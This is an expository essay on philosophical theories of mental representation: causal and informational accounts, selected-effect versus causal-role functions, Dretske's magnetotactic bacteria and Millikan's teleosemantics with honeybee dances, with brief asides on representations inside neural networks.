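# Teleological and non-teleological representation in minds and machines

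## What it means for an inner state to have a purpose

Mental representations are states inside a thinking system that stand for things, usually things outside it. Cognitive scientists posit them to explain how people, animals and machines manage tasks. For example, a pedestrian who sees a cab coming steps back because of a state in her brain that is about the cab. How matter can be about something is an old puzzle, which *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) traces from Aristotle, who compared perception to wax taking the imprint of a ring, to Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that directedness at an object is what makes a phenomenon mental. The most actively developed answer of the last forty years is teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state is about something because of a function, which is something the state or the mechanism around it is supposed to do. Other theories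 leave functions out and rely on correlation, structure or what a scientist finds useful to say.

In a seasonal climate, a tree adds roughly one ring of wood a year, so a stump with twelve rings usually comes from a tree that lived twelve years. The rings carry information about the tree's age, which a forester can use. But the tree did not grow them in order to record anything, and, as Martínez points out, nothing in the tree reads them, so any use they have as a record is for the forester.

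An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a circuit and lights the furnace. We can easily say that its bend is "supposed to" track the temperature, since that is why the strip is there. The American philosopher Fred Dretske used this example in the 1980s, and *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) notes that in his account the thermostat's designer determines the strip's function.

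Some neurons in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, fire when a bright patch lies beside a darker one at a particular angle. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) notes that the classic description of these neurons is "edge detectors". No designer put them there, but they seem more like the strip than like tree rings, since later stages of vision use their output and an animal that could not find the edges of things would fare badly. If these cells are supposed to carry information, it is for the animal's use.

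The fourth case is a pattern of activation in a language model, which requires some background on neural networks. A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. The input, such as a picture or text, enters as a list of numbers x. A layer multiplies these numbers by the numbers in W, sums the products, adds the numbers in b, and applies a simple function f. This gives a new list, h = f(Wx + b), which the next layer takes as its input. The numbers in W and b, called weights, stay the same from one input to the next, while the network computes the numbers in h, called activations, anew for each input. Real language models have more elaborate layers, but they also have fixed weights and changing activations. Weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A formula called the loss measures how bad the network's output is, and an algorithm changes each weight w to w − η·∂L/∂w,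 where L is the loss and η is a small step size, so that the loss goes down a little. A language model's usual task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the loss is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.

After many rounds of this, a network has inner states that nobody planned. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, mention image classifiers that learn from raw pixels, whose early layers may come to work as edge detectors, much like the cells in the cortex. Suppose a pattern of activations in a language model appears whenever the text is in French and rarely otherwise. The pattern carries information about the language of the text, but it is hard to say whether it is supposed to. An engineer chose the loss but not the pattern. Training produced the pattern, perhaps because it helped prediction and perhaps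 as a by-product, and later layers may depend on it or ignore it. It could be like a tree ring that a researcher has learned to read, or it could be closer to the strip or the neuron.

### Why a correlation is never wrong

A representation is a state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Its vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, and its content is what that state represents. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, illustrates the distinction with an adding device. The device's physical states can be paired with numbers so that whenever it goes through the states for n and m, they cause it to enter the state for n + m. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents. But such mappings are easy to find, as Egan says, and most philosophers require a stronger connection between vehicle and content before they call a state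 a representation.

An item's function is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to whatever it happens to do. The heart's function is to pump blood, even though it also makes a thumping sound that doctors can use. An item can have a function it is unable to perform. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. Defenders of teleological theories use "supposed to" as a description, without implying a command or a moral judgment. Philosophers disagree about what it describes. Candidates include the past effects for which selection kept the item and the item's contribution to some capacity of the whole it belongs to.

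Misrepresentation occurs when a representation gets its object wrong, and many philosophers treat the possibility of it as the test of genuine representation. Correlation alone fails this test, as the crudest causal theory shows, though nobody holds it. On this theory, a state R represents cats if and only if cats, and nothing else, cause R. Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat in front of her. She seems to be mistaken. But a fox has now caused R, so by the theory R cannot represent cats. It must represent what always causes it, which is something that is either a cat or a small fox. Since there was a small fox in front of her, the theory counts her belief as true. The same happens with every other mistake, because anything that causes R becomes part of its content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". It is also called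 the error problem.

Loosening "always" to "mostly" does not help. Suppose cats cause ninety-five of a hundred occurrences of R and small foxes cause the other five. R is then a good sign of a cat but a perfect sign of a cat or a small fox, so a theory based on the strongest correlation will give R the wrong content. It may even give R the content of some pattern of light on Joan's retina, which probably correlates with R more closely than any animal does.

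Baker and colleagues get a similar result with prism glasses, which flip the image entering the eyes. Someone who has just put them on will reach left for an object on the right. Yet the states of her visual system depend on the object's location as regularly as anyone else's and hold as much information about it, so no measure of statistical dependence will show that something has gone wrong.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, accepted that information, as he defined it, exists whether or not anyone uses it and cannot be false. A signal carries the information that there is a cat only if there is a cat. Beliefs can be false, so there must be more to a belief than the information in it. Dretske proposed that a false belief is a structure that fails in a role it acquired through learning.

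Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that a causal theory should count only the causes at work in normal conditions. For example, twelve tree rings mean twelve years if the weather was normal, but a very bad season may leave no ring. Similarly, one could say that R means cat because only cats cause it in good light and at a sensible distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses the difficulties with this approach. Even in good light, an animal affects the brain through an image on the retina, so there is as much reason to count the image as the content as there is to count the animal. It is also unclear why R should mean *cat* rather than *cat in good light*. Martínez also questions who decides which conditions are normal. The theory was meant to explain what a brain state represents for the creature that has it, but if scientists decide, it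 explains only what the state represents for them.

Functions may explain how an inner state can misrepresent. If R is supposed to occur when a cat is there, then R fails when a fox triggers it, much as an injured gland fails, but its function stays the same. This explanation depends on a good account of functions, and Stich doubted that the everyday notion was precise enough. In his example, Clyde beats his dog Fido when he comes home drunk, and when he is drunk he fumbles with the lock. Fido learns to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. The inner state that sends Fido downstairs indicates a certain sound, but also a man fumbling at a lock, a drunk man, a man in a nasty mood, and a beating for any dog that stays put. Stich had no idea how to decide which of these it is the state's function to indicate, and teleosemantic theories differ largely in how they try to decide.

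### Two questions, and whose purpose

Fido's state fairly clearly represents something, but it is quite unclear what. The literature treats these as separate questions. The status question is what makes a state a representation at all, and why, for instance, some patterns of neural activity should qualify when the colour of a neuron does not. The content question is what a state represents, given that it is a representation. For example, place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and most researchers think they represent places rather than days of the week, but a theory has to explain why. Someone can be sure of the answer to one question and not the other. They may accept that the edge-detecting neuron represents something without knowing whether its content is an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a scrap of texture, all of which Baker and colleagues list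 as candidates. With tree rings, everyone knows what they correlate with, but it is unclear whether they represent anything.

If something has a purpose, we can also ask whom that purpose is for. People can give almost anything a purpose. The per cent sign and the red octagon at a crossroads mean what they do by common agreement. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, retells the story of the Weather Rock, which hangs from a tree at an Australian club beside a sign explaining that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. Unlike the rock, a thermometer was built for its job, but Müller still asks whether it represents temperature in itself or only for someone, such as its makers.

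The thermostat is a harder case than tree rings because it has something like a reader inside. Its switch responds to the bend of the metal strip, whereas no part of a tree responds to the number of its rings. But the strip's purpose still comes from a designer, and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. A theory of mind cannot rest on purposes that designers assign, because a designer's intention itself has content that the theory would need to explain. For this reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories explains, the functions that ground the content of thought must not depend on anyone's thoughts. Dretske held that living things meet this requirement, since some of their inner states acquire a function without a designer.

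Researchers can also assign a purpose to a brain region without noticing. The fusiform face area, for example, responds to faces. Suppose it responds in the same way to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. If the region represents whatever its activity correlates with, it represents faces-or-outlets and is right both times. Its response to the outlet is a mistake if its task is to pick out other people, but that task is the researcher's hypothesis. Baker and colleagues, who discuss the example, concede that a study of what information a region holds, and how easily one could extract it, cannot settle which description of the task is correct.

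### Where the line falls

A teleological representation is a state whose status as a representation, or content, depends on a function it has in or for the system. A non-teleological representation is a state that people call a representation because it correlates with something, mirrors that thing's structure or is useful in an explanation, whether or not it has such a function.

Authors draw this line in different places and give it different names. Dretske contrasted indicating with representing. An older distinction is between natural meaning, as when smoke means fire, and the non-natural meaning of a sentence, which can be false. Landau and Keren distinguish an engineering sense of "representation", which covers any internal encoding that a model can work with, from the more demanding philosophical sense. Baker and colleagues distinguish three grades. In the loosest, a state represents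 anything it depends on, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. The second requires the information to be useful or in a usable form, and the third requires the system to actually use it.

An inner state can affect behaviour without having a purpose. A brain tumour, for example, changes what a person does but is not for anything. *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) treats effect and purpose as separate criteria. On its account, a neural representation correlates with its content, has a characteristic effect on behaviour, and serves a goal through that behaviour. Teleosemantics makes purpose part of the definition of representation. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* takes representations to be states with the biological function of guiding behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation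 Genesis* (2026) summarises teleosemantics as requiring both the right history of selection and the right downstream use.

Some authors try to define representation in artificial networks without appealing to a history of selection. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes its conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must correlate with a property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. None of these conditions mentions selection, but the last may still depend on purpose. Suppose a researcher feeds the model an English sentence, overwrites the activations with the French pattern, and the model continues in French. The pattern drives the model's behavior, but calling it *wrong* about the sentence requires a standard by which it should have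 been absent. The obvious standard is the model's task, which raises the question of whether that task belongs to the model or to the people who trained it.

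## From information to function, 1973 to 1988

In the 1970s two American philosophers, Larry Wright and Robert Cummins, gave different explanations of why the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound. Wright appealed to why hearts are there, while Cummins appealed to what they contribute to a larger system. Their disagreement matters for representation because a state that can misrepresent seems to need a function it can fail to perform, and critics of Cummins think his account leaves no room for such failures. In the 1980s Dretske combined a function of Wright's kind with his own theory of information, and found that a bacterium containing a magnet posed a problem for the combined account.

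### Why the heart is there

Wright proposed in 1973, and restated in 1976, that the function of X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. He meant this to cover tools as well as organs. A corkscrew is in the drawer because it pulls corks. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because hearts thump, so the heart's function is pumping rather than thumping.

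A trait's past effects can help explain why the trait exists now. The philosopher of biology Justin Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which apparently deter biting flies. Stripes deterred flies in the past, striped zebras had more offspring than plain ones as a result, and this is part of the reason zebras have stripes today. The flies that a zebra deters now cannot explain why it has stripes, but the explanation relies only on the effects of earlier stripes, so nothing has to work backward in time.

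Wright's wording counts too many effects as functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who grips an electrified pole and cannot let go because of the current. His grip continues because it lets the current run through him, so by Wright's analysis that is the function of the grip. Wright accepted the counterexample in 2010 and added that the effect must be good in some sense, which for natural selection means adaptive. Most of his successors instead required that a process of selection link the effect to the item.

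The best-known definition of this kind comes from the philosopher Karen Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*. A proper function of an organ or other trait is whatever traits of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the trait. (Inclusive fitness is success in passing on genes, including through relatives.) Hearts pumped blood in ancestral animals, which helped them survive and reproduce, so selection favoured the genes for hearts. Those hearts also thumped, but thumping is not a function of the heart because it did not help. Functions defined this way are called selected-effect functions. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, call the theory the most widely accepted of those that define functions by causal history, although they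 reject it.

The definition needs a limit on how far back selection counts. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. Some versions therefore count only recent selection. This creates a difficulty when a trait has no variants left for selection to act on. One proposal is that such a trait keeps its function as long as it is still useful.

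García-Valdecasas and Deacon also review some standard objections. William Harvey worked out what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, which may look like mere luck if functions depend on selection. This objection seems weak. Garson treats the theory as a claim about what functions are, like the claim that water is H₂O, and people could identify water long before they knew its chemistry. New traits are a more serious problem. If a mutation gives an animal a useful new structure, that structure has not yet been selected for anything, so the theory implies that its benefits are not yet its function. Later authors extend selection to learning and retention within a lifetime, which helps with new brain states but not with a structure that has just appeared.

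### What the heart contributes

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denied that a function explains why an organ is there. One of his examples is the contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water from certain single-celled organisms, which would otherwise burst in fresh water. Some marine species also have the sac, even though they have the opposite problem. Cummins thought that both groups have it because they inherited a genetic plan that specifies it, although its function differs between them. Mutations change such plans regardless of what the resulting structures will do, and selection can remove bad plans but not rewrite them.

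The argument is sound for a single organism, which has its vacuole because of the genes it inherited. But functions may still help explain why a trait is common. Cummins allowed that selection helps explain why there are organisms of a given sort, and Garson takes function statements to explain why a trait is present at some frequency in a population. McClamrock, in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, goes further and argues that the function of an evolved structure can help explain both its presence and its character.

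Cummins's own account starts from how scientists explain a complicated ability. A factory can build a car because each worker or machine on the line can do some simpler task and the line puts these tasks in the right order. A worker may also be able to sing, but singing is not his function on the line, because it doesn't help explain how the line builds cars. In general, a part of a system has the causal-role function of doing F, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity C, if the part can do F and A correctly explains C partly by citing that ability.

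The heart has the function of pumping relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. It might have another function relative to another analysis. If a psychologist explained a baby's ability to settle on its mother's chest partly by the regular thump of her heart, the heart would function as a noise-maker in that explanation. Cummins did not find this absurd. He thought "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong mainly because we usually have circulation in mind.

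One worry is that this account counts too many effects as functions. The circulatory system makes a throbbing noise, and the heart's ability to beat at different rates explains its tempo, but it would be strange to conclude that the heart is for throbbing. Cummins replied that an analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when much depends on how the parts are organised. The analysis of the noise has almost none of these features. But they are matters of degree, as Cummins admitted, so there is no sharp line between parts that have functions and parts that merely have effects.

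His account does fit some biological usage better than Wright's. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, or even became a waste of energy, a biologist studying flight would still say that the wings function to make it possible. Godfrey-Smith resists merging the two accounts, and Garson also accepts that scientists use "function" in more than one sense. A theory of representation has to settle which sense it can use. Theories that use the causal-role sense need some other way to explain error.

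### Hearts that cannot pump

By Neander's definition, a heart that disease has left unable to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. Garson makes the general point that an item's history determines whether it has a function, even if its present dispositions leave it unable to perform that function. Likewise, the damaged pineal gland counts as malfunctioning because selection favoured glands of its type for secreting melatonin. Wright's original analysis does not obviously give this result because, unlike Neander's definition, it requires the effect to follow from the item's being there.

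Cummins's definition requires a part to be able to perform its function. He wrote that if the function of something in a system is to pump, then it must be capable of pumping there. On this definition, a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. Its abilities have changed, but it is hard to see what it is failing to do. Garson makes the same point with a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the leg extend. If "function" covers only the activities a structure makes possible, the kneecap no longer makes some of them possible, but it is not malfunctioning.

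Cummins knew that people also speak of functions that a thing cannot perform. We might say that a device's function is to prevent accidents, even if it fails to prevent them, because someone designed it for that purpose. He set such cases aside because brains and organisms do not have designers and, he noted, a complex computer's real function may differ from its intended one.

Some defenders of causal-role functions accept the consequence. The philosopher Paul Davies argued in 2001 that biology does not need a notion of malfunction. A doctor can still say that the heart has stopped pumping, that hearts usually pump, and that the patient will die. But Neander held that biology needs a normative notion of function, one that allows for malfunction, and that such a notion must take history into account.

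Others try to explain malfunction as a departure from what is statistically normal. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), defined health as the ability to perform all typical physiological functions with at least typical efficiency. On his view, most diseases are internal states that reduce some functional ability below the level typical of the species. A heart that cannot pump is far below this level, and we can tell this without knowing anything about evolution.

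But if a pollutant damaged every pineal gland in a species, low secretion would become typical and the damaged glands would count as normal. Boorse made an exception for universal injuries from the environment, which handles this case but suggests that statistics alone do not determine what is normal. The selected-effect theory does not need the exception, at least until selection has had time to change the gland's function.

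A further difficulty is that a representation can be false most of the time, even in a typical animal. Suppose a rabbit's alarm goes off at ten harmless shadows for every hawk. This could be a good arrangement, because a false alarm uses only a little energy and a missed hawk is fatal. Ten out of eleven alarms are false, but comparing this rabbit with the typical rabbit does not reveal the error, because the typical rabbit has the same false alarms. The selected-effect theory can explain why they are false, since the alarm was selected for what it did on the rare occasions when there was a hawk. A false representation therefore need not come from a broken mechanism. The rabbit's alarm system is working as well as it ever did, but on most occasions it does not achieve what it is for.

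Davies has argued that selected-effect functions do not allow malfunction either, and in a review of *Functions* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews he calls the theory fatally flawed. If an item belongs to a functional type only when it can do what the type was selected for, a heart that cannot pump does not belong to the type and so does not have the function. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, accepts that historical theories need adjusting and proposes two conditions for membership that a malfunctioning item can meet. Neander and Alex Rosenberg's work on lineages suggests another solution, which is to trace which hearts descend from which through the mechanisms of inheritance, and then divide the lineage where selection for pumping began and ended. A damaged heart would then belong to the part selected for pumping because of its ancestry, even if it cannot pump.

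### From indicating to representing

Dretske began with information and added functions later. In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the standard for carrying information is very strict. Without the part of the definition that mentions what the receiver already knows, which a theory of mind cannot take for granted, it says that a state R indicates a condition C if and only if

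C obtains, and P(C | R) = 1, given the channel conditions.

P(C | R) is the probability of C given that R has occurred. The channel conditions are background facts, such as intact wiring, that the definition holds fixed.

Requiring a probability of one avoids two problems that a lower threshold, such as 0.9, would create. Suppose a signal makes it 0.9 probable that the cat is in the kitchen and 0.9 probable that the dog is in the garden. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the signal would carry each piece of information without carrying the two together. Similar losses would build up as a message passed from one signal to the next.

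The requirement that C obtains rules out false information. In ordinary conditions, a certain bend of a thermostat's metal strip guarantees that the room is cold. But holding an ice cube against the strip can bend it the same way in a warm room. The room is then not cold, so by Dretske's definition the bend carries no information that it is.

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something. Such a state misrepresents when it occurs without the condition it is supposed to indicate. He relied on a historical notion of function. In his account, information determines what the state is about, and the function makes error possible.

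The two halves do not fit together perfectly. The rabbit's alarm never guaranteed a hawk, so strictly speaking it never indicated one, and it is hard to see how selection could have favoured it for indicating hawks. One could count the absence of misleading shadows among the channel conditions, but these would then start to look like Stampe's normal conditions. We would also need to know why misleading shadows count as a fault in the channel when they are most of what the rabbit sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the strict definition of information and the notion of channel conditions among the sources of trouble for Dretske's theory.

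### The bacteria and the bar magnet

Dretske had a different worry, which came from real organisms. Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) describes aquatic bacteria with internal compasses called magnetosomes, particles of magnetic mineral that line the cell up with the earth's field. The field lines are inclined, so a bacterium that swims along them in the right direction also moves down toward the mud. The bacteria in Dretske's example cannot tolerate oxygen, which is scarce in the sediment, and they have no other way to detect where oxygen is low.

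The magnetosomes are supposed to indicate the direction of oxygen-free conditions, but a bar magnet held nearby can make them lead the bacteria up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. This seems to be the kind of case Dretske was looking for as "nature's way of making a mistake", a misrepresentation that doesn't depend on a designer or an interpreter.

But whether the magnetosomes misrepresent anything depends on their function. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the bar magnet causes an error about oxygen. If it is to indicate geomagnetic north, the bar magnet causes an error about direction. If it is to indicate *local* magnetic north, the direction of the field where the bacterium is, there is no error. The bar magnet changes the local field and the magnetosomes line up with it correctly, even though the bacterium dies.

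A history of selection does not obviously settle what a magnetosome represents. Ancestral magnetosomes lined up with the local field, which pointed them toward the sediment and so kept the bacteria alive. Each step contributed to fitness, so each seems to satisfy Neander's definition of function. The same is true of the heart, which circulates blood by pumping and so delivers oxygen. It rarely matters which step we call the heart's function. The choice matters for a representation because each step gives it a different content, and under some of these contents a mistake becomes a success.

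It would do little harm to conclude that bacteria represent nothing, but the problem also arises for people, as the retinal image already showed for Stampe's theory. Someone who looks at a chair across the room detects it only through light and a pattern on her retina, yet she sees a solid object some distance away, and she walks over and sits on it. A theory of content has to solve the problem of distal content, which is to explain why her state represents the chair and not the light or the retinal pattern.

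Adding a second detector does not solve the problem. Suppose the bacteria could also find deep water by sensing that the light had dimmed. An inner state that responded to either clue would no longer be tied to magnetism, but its function could still be to indicate *local magnetic north or reduced light*. If someone then used a bar magnet, this content would again be true. Each further detector would only add another alternative to the content.

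### Learning new routes

Dretske answered in 1986 that a creature can represent something distant if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. A rat, for example, might have an inner state R that makes it freeze. At first only the smell of a cat triggers R. After some bad experiences, the bell on the cat's collar triggers it too, and later so does the creak of the cat flap. The rat has learned these triggers by conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a new stimulus because of what goes with it. The list of nearby triggers could keep growing, so there is no fixed list, such as *smell or bell or creak*, that R has had the function of indicating all along. But each trigger joined the list because of its connection with the cat, and R can have the function of indicating the cat throughout.

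The proposal explains why a flexible animal seems to be tracking an object when a bacterium seems only to be reacting to a stimulus. Philosophers disagree about whether it solves the problem. Barry Loewer discussed it critically in 1987, and Garson and Peter Schulte were still debating it in 2019 and 2022. At any given time the rat has a finite list of triggers, and it is unclear why its ability to add to the list later should affect what R represents now. Dretske could reply that R's function comes from the process that put the triggers on the list, and that this process was sensitive to cats. But the process had no direct access to cats either. The bell became a trigger because it occurred with a certain smell, or with the pain of a scratch, and these are as close to the rat as the sound of the bell. So it is also unclear whether the learning process was responding to cats or only to these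 nearer stimuli.

The requirement also excludes too much. Animals are born with sensory systems that seem able to get things wrong before any learning, and some psychologists think some basic human concepts are innate. If representing a distant object required the ability to learn new ways to detect it, an inborn system without that ability could not misrepresent the object, however badly it misled the animal.

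In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general condition for determinate content, though he kept it for the content that explains what an animal does. In conditioning, an inner state comes to control a movement because of what it indicates, so what it indicates helps to explain why the animal now moves as it does. With an inborn reflex, the animal's genes explain the connection between state and movement. This change made room for innate representations, but it also gave up the only solution Dretske had offered to the problem of distal content in their case. He could no longer explain why an inborn visual state should represent an object across the room and not the light coming from it.

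## Purpose fixed by use: Millikan's theory from 1984

Dretske looked for the content of an inner state among the things that the state indicates, whereas the American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan started with what an organism does with the state. Her book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, published in 1984, two years before Dretske's account of misrepresentation, argues that content depends on what had to be true for the mechanism that uses a representation to do its job. This suggests a solution to the problem of distal content that also works for inborn states. On this view, when someone uses a visual state to find a seat, the state represents the chair rather than the light on her retina, because she needs a chair to sit down.

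Millikan's functions are selected-effect functions, but of a broader kind than Neander's. Millikan (2021) explains in *Biofunctions* that a thing has a proper function if it is in some sense a copy of earlier things whose effects helped keep the copying going. ("Proper" here means "its own", not "correct".) Hearts have proper functions, and so do tools, customs and words. People keep using a word, for example, partly because of the effects it has had on listeners. As in Neander's theory, an item that cannot perform its function, such as a deaf ear, still has that function.

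### Producers, consumers and mapping rules

When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. In Millikan's terms, the slap is a signal, the beaver that slaps is its producer, and the beavers that dive are its consumers. The producer and consumer can also be two mechanisms inside one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its muscles.

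Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, requires the two to be cooperating mechanisms, each of which evolved to rely on the other's working properly. Many useful signs therefore do not count as representations on this theory. An owl can find a mouse by its rustling, but mice do not rustle in order to guide owls. Tree rings are excluded for the same reason.

A signal also belongs to a set of related signals. Slaps occur at different times and places, and each one corresponds to danger at its own time and place. Millikan calls this kind of systematic correspondence a mapping rule. As with Egan's adding device, it is easy to find some rule that pairs slaps with conditions in the world, so the theory has to specify which rule gives the content. Millikan uses history to pick out the rule. Beavers still dive at the sound of a slap because doing so saved beavers' lives on some past occasions.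 Diving worked on those occasions because there was danger where and when the slap occurred. Without danger, diving only wasted energy. A slap therefore represents danger at that place and time.

Millikan calls the conditions in such an explanation "Normal", with a capital N because they need not be usual. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may go off many times without need for each time it keeps something out of the eye. The Normal condition for blinking is that something is about to hit the eye, however rarely that happens. These explanations can be more or less detailed, and Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, takes the content to be the condition that appears in the least detailed one.

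Putting these parts together, a signal R represents a condition S if:

1. R passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other;
2. R belongs to a set of signals, and a mapping rule m pairs each signal with a condition, with m(R) = S; and
3. the match between signals and conditions under m helps to explain how past consumers did their job on the occasions that kept consumers of that kind in existence.

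R is true if S obtains and false if it does not.

A representation only needs to have matched the world often enough in the past to be worth relying on. So the rabbit's frequent false alarms can still represent hawks, and the theory doesn't need Dretske's guarantee or his channel conditions. The theory also gives a definite answer about the bacteria with magnets. The magnetosomes are the producer, and the consumer is whatever drives the cell forward. Swimming where the magnets pointed helped ancestral bacteria because there was less oxygen that way. This explanation doesn't mention magnetism, which is needed only to explain how the magnetosomes pointed the right way. So the content concerns oxygen, and a bar magnet causes a real error. This answer depends on using the least detailed explanation, since a fuller one would also mention the magnetic field.

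### Two honeybee dances

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances for the other workers. In the main part of the dance she runs in a straight line up, down or across the comb while waggling her body. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the food, as seen from the hive, and a longer run corresponds to a greater distance. The distances below come from Artiga, who warns that they are not accurate for real bees. Let a be the angle of the run, measured clockwise from straight up, and let t be its duration in seconds. The mapping rule is then:

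direction of the nectar = direction of the sun + a

distance of the nectar = 800 × t metres

Suppose it is noon in Europe and the sun is due south, at 180 degrees on the compass. One bee runs straight up for one second, so a = 0 and t = 1. Her dance represents nectar 800 metres away, due south. Another bee runs at 90 degrees to the right of vertical for a quarter of a second. Her dance represents nectar 200 metres away at 180 + 90 = 270 degrees, which is due west. If she danced the same way later in the afternoon, with the sun at 225 degrees, her dance would represent nectar to the northwest, at 315 degrees. The time of the dance is therefore part of the signal. The rule also gives a content to dances that no bee has performed, because turning the run by any angle turns the represented direction of the food by the same angle.

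The second bee's noon dance is false if there is no nectar 200 metres west of the hive. Perhaps she found flowers 200 metres away at 240 degrees, but her dance was off by 30 degrees. Workers who followed it would then end up about 100 metres from the flowers.

The dance is false even if these workers find nectar by luck. Millikan imagines bees that come across nectar on the way, bees that a strong wind blows onto nectar somewhere else, and bees that fly into a trap whose owner takes them to a good site. Similar things may have happened to their ancestors, but the match between dances and the location of nectar, not any such accident, explains most of the nectar that bees have gathered by following dances. A dance can also be true and do no good, for instance if a bird eats the workers before they arrive.

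### Functions for things that are new

A bee's dance may be the first with exactly its angle and duration. It then has no ancestors of exactly the same kind whose effects could give it a function. Many human thoughts are new in the same way, such as Millikan's examples of the belief that persimmons cure mumps and the desire to climb Mount Everest backward. If content depends on function, these thoughts need functions too.

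Millikan's solution starts with a chameleon whose skin changes to match its surroundings. (Real chameleons may change colour partly or mainly to signal to each other, but the simpler story is enough here.) The function of the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in its skin is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on, not to make it a particular colour such as green or brown. This is a relational function, meaning a function of producing something that bears a certain relation to something else.

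Suppose the chameleon climbs onto a branch with an unusual pattern of moss and lichen. For the moment, the mechanism has the function of producing that pattern. Millikan calls this an adapted function, and it follows from the relational function together with the actual background. The new pattern on the skin also has a function, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. This is a derived function, because the pattern gets it from the mechanism that produced it. The pattern has this function even though no chameleon has ever looked like this before.

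A product inherits only some of its producer's functions. Roloff states the condition for inheritance more exactly in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Suppose a mechanism has the functions F1 and F2, and performs F2 by first performing F1. If it makes an item in the course of performing F1, and does so in roughly the Normal way, the item has F2 as a derived function. The chameleon's mechanism hides the animal by changing its skin, so the changed skin has the function of hiding the animal. The skin does not inherit any unrelated functions the mechanism may have.

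The product can also be defective and still have its function. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan (1989) points out that producers sometimes work in poor conditions and turn out items that cannot do what they are for. If a slight fault left the chameleon too pale for its branch, its skin would still have the function of hiding it. This matters for representation because it must be possible for a new belief to be false. Likewise, the second bee's dance has the derived function of sending workers 200 metres west, and so of bringing in nectar, whether or not there is any nectar there. More generally, a state that occurs only once can have a function if the mechanism that made it has a suitable function to pass on. This might apply even to a network's activations.

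Garson, who prefers to widen the notion of selection, finds this solution clumsy because Millikan's theory first denies functions to things without ancestors and then brings them back through a second category. Roloff replies that the second category adds nothing to the first. If a mechanism is supposed to match the skin to the background, and the background is grey and green, then the mechanism is supposed to make the skin grey and green. Millikan makes a similar point about identical twins, one of whom plays the violin and the other the clarinet. The violinist has callouses on the fingertips of the left hand, and the clarinettist has one on the right thumb. We can say that these callouses have different functions, since they protect different places, or the same function, since they all protect whatever is underneath. These are two descriptions of the same facts, so Roloff's reply seems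 right, at least for callouses and chameleons.

It is less clear how far the solution extends. Bees can vary the angle and length of a dance, but every dance is still about nectar, and Garson doubts that such variation could explain how people think about communism. Roloff answers that the mechanisms that form human concepts may have a much broader relational function, such as producing a concept of whatever the person has just come across. Someone who hears about democracy for the first time would then acquire a concept with the derived function of collecting information about democracies. Such mechanisms would be enough to explain thoughts like these, but whether people have them is a question about the brain, and Millikan concedes that we do not yet know much about how concepts normally develop.

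### Signals that describe and direct

In 1957 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe noted that someone can use a grocery list either to decide what to buy or to record what is already in the bag. If the list and the bag differ, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a guide to shopping, and in the list when it is a record. Millikan calls representations used as guides directive and those used as records descriptive. The function of a directive representation is to guide its consumer to bring about what it represents. A descriptive one represents a condition that must already hold for its consumer to succeed in the Normal way.

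Simple signals are often both descriptive and directive. When a hen finds food she calls, and her chicks run to her. The call's function is to get the chicks to come and eat, so its directive content is *come here and eat*. Coming helps them only if there is food, so its descriptive content is *there is food here*. Similarly, the second bee's dance represents nectar 200 metres to the west and directs the workers to fly there. Millikan named such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after a Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end.

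Millikan considers these representations more primitive than beliefs and desires. A chick that only believed there was food nearby would stay where it was unless it also wanted food and could combine the two. The call makes the chick run without any such reasoning.

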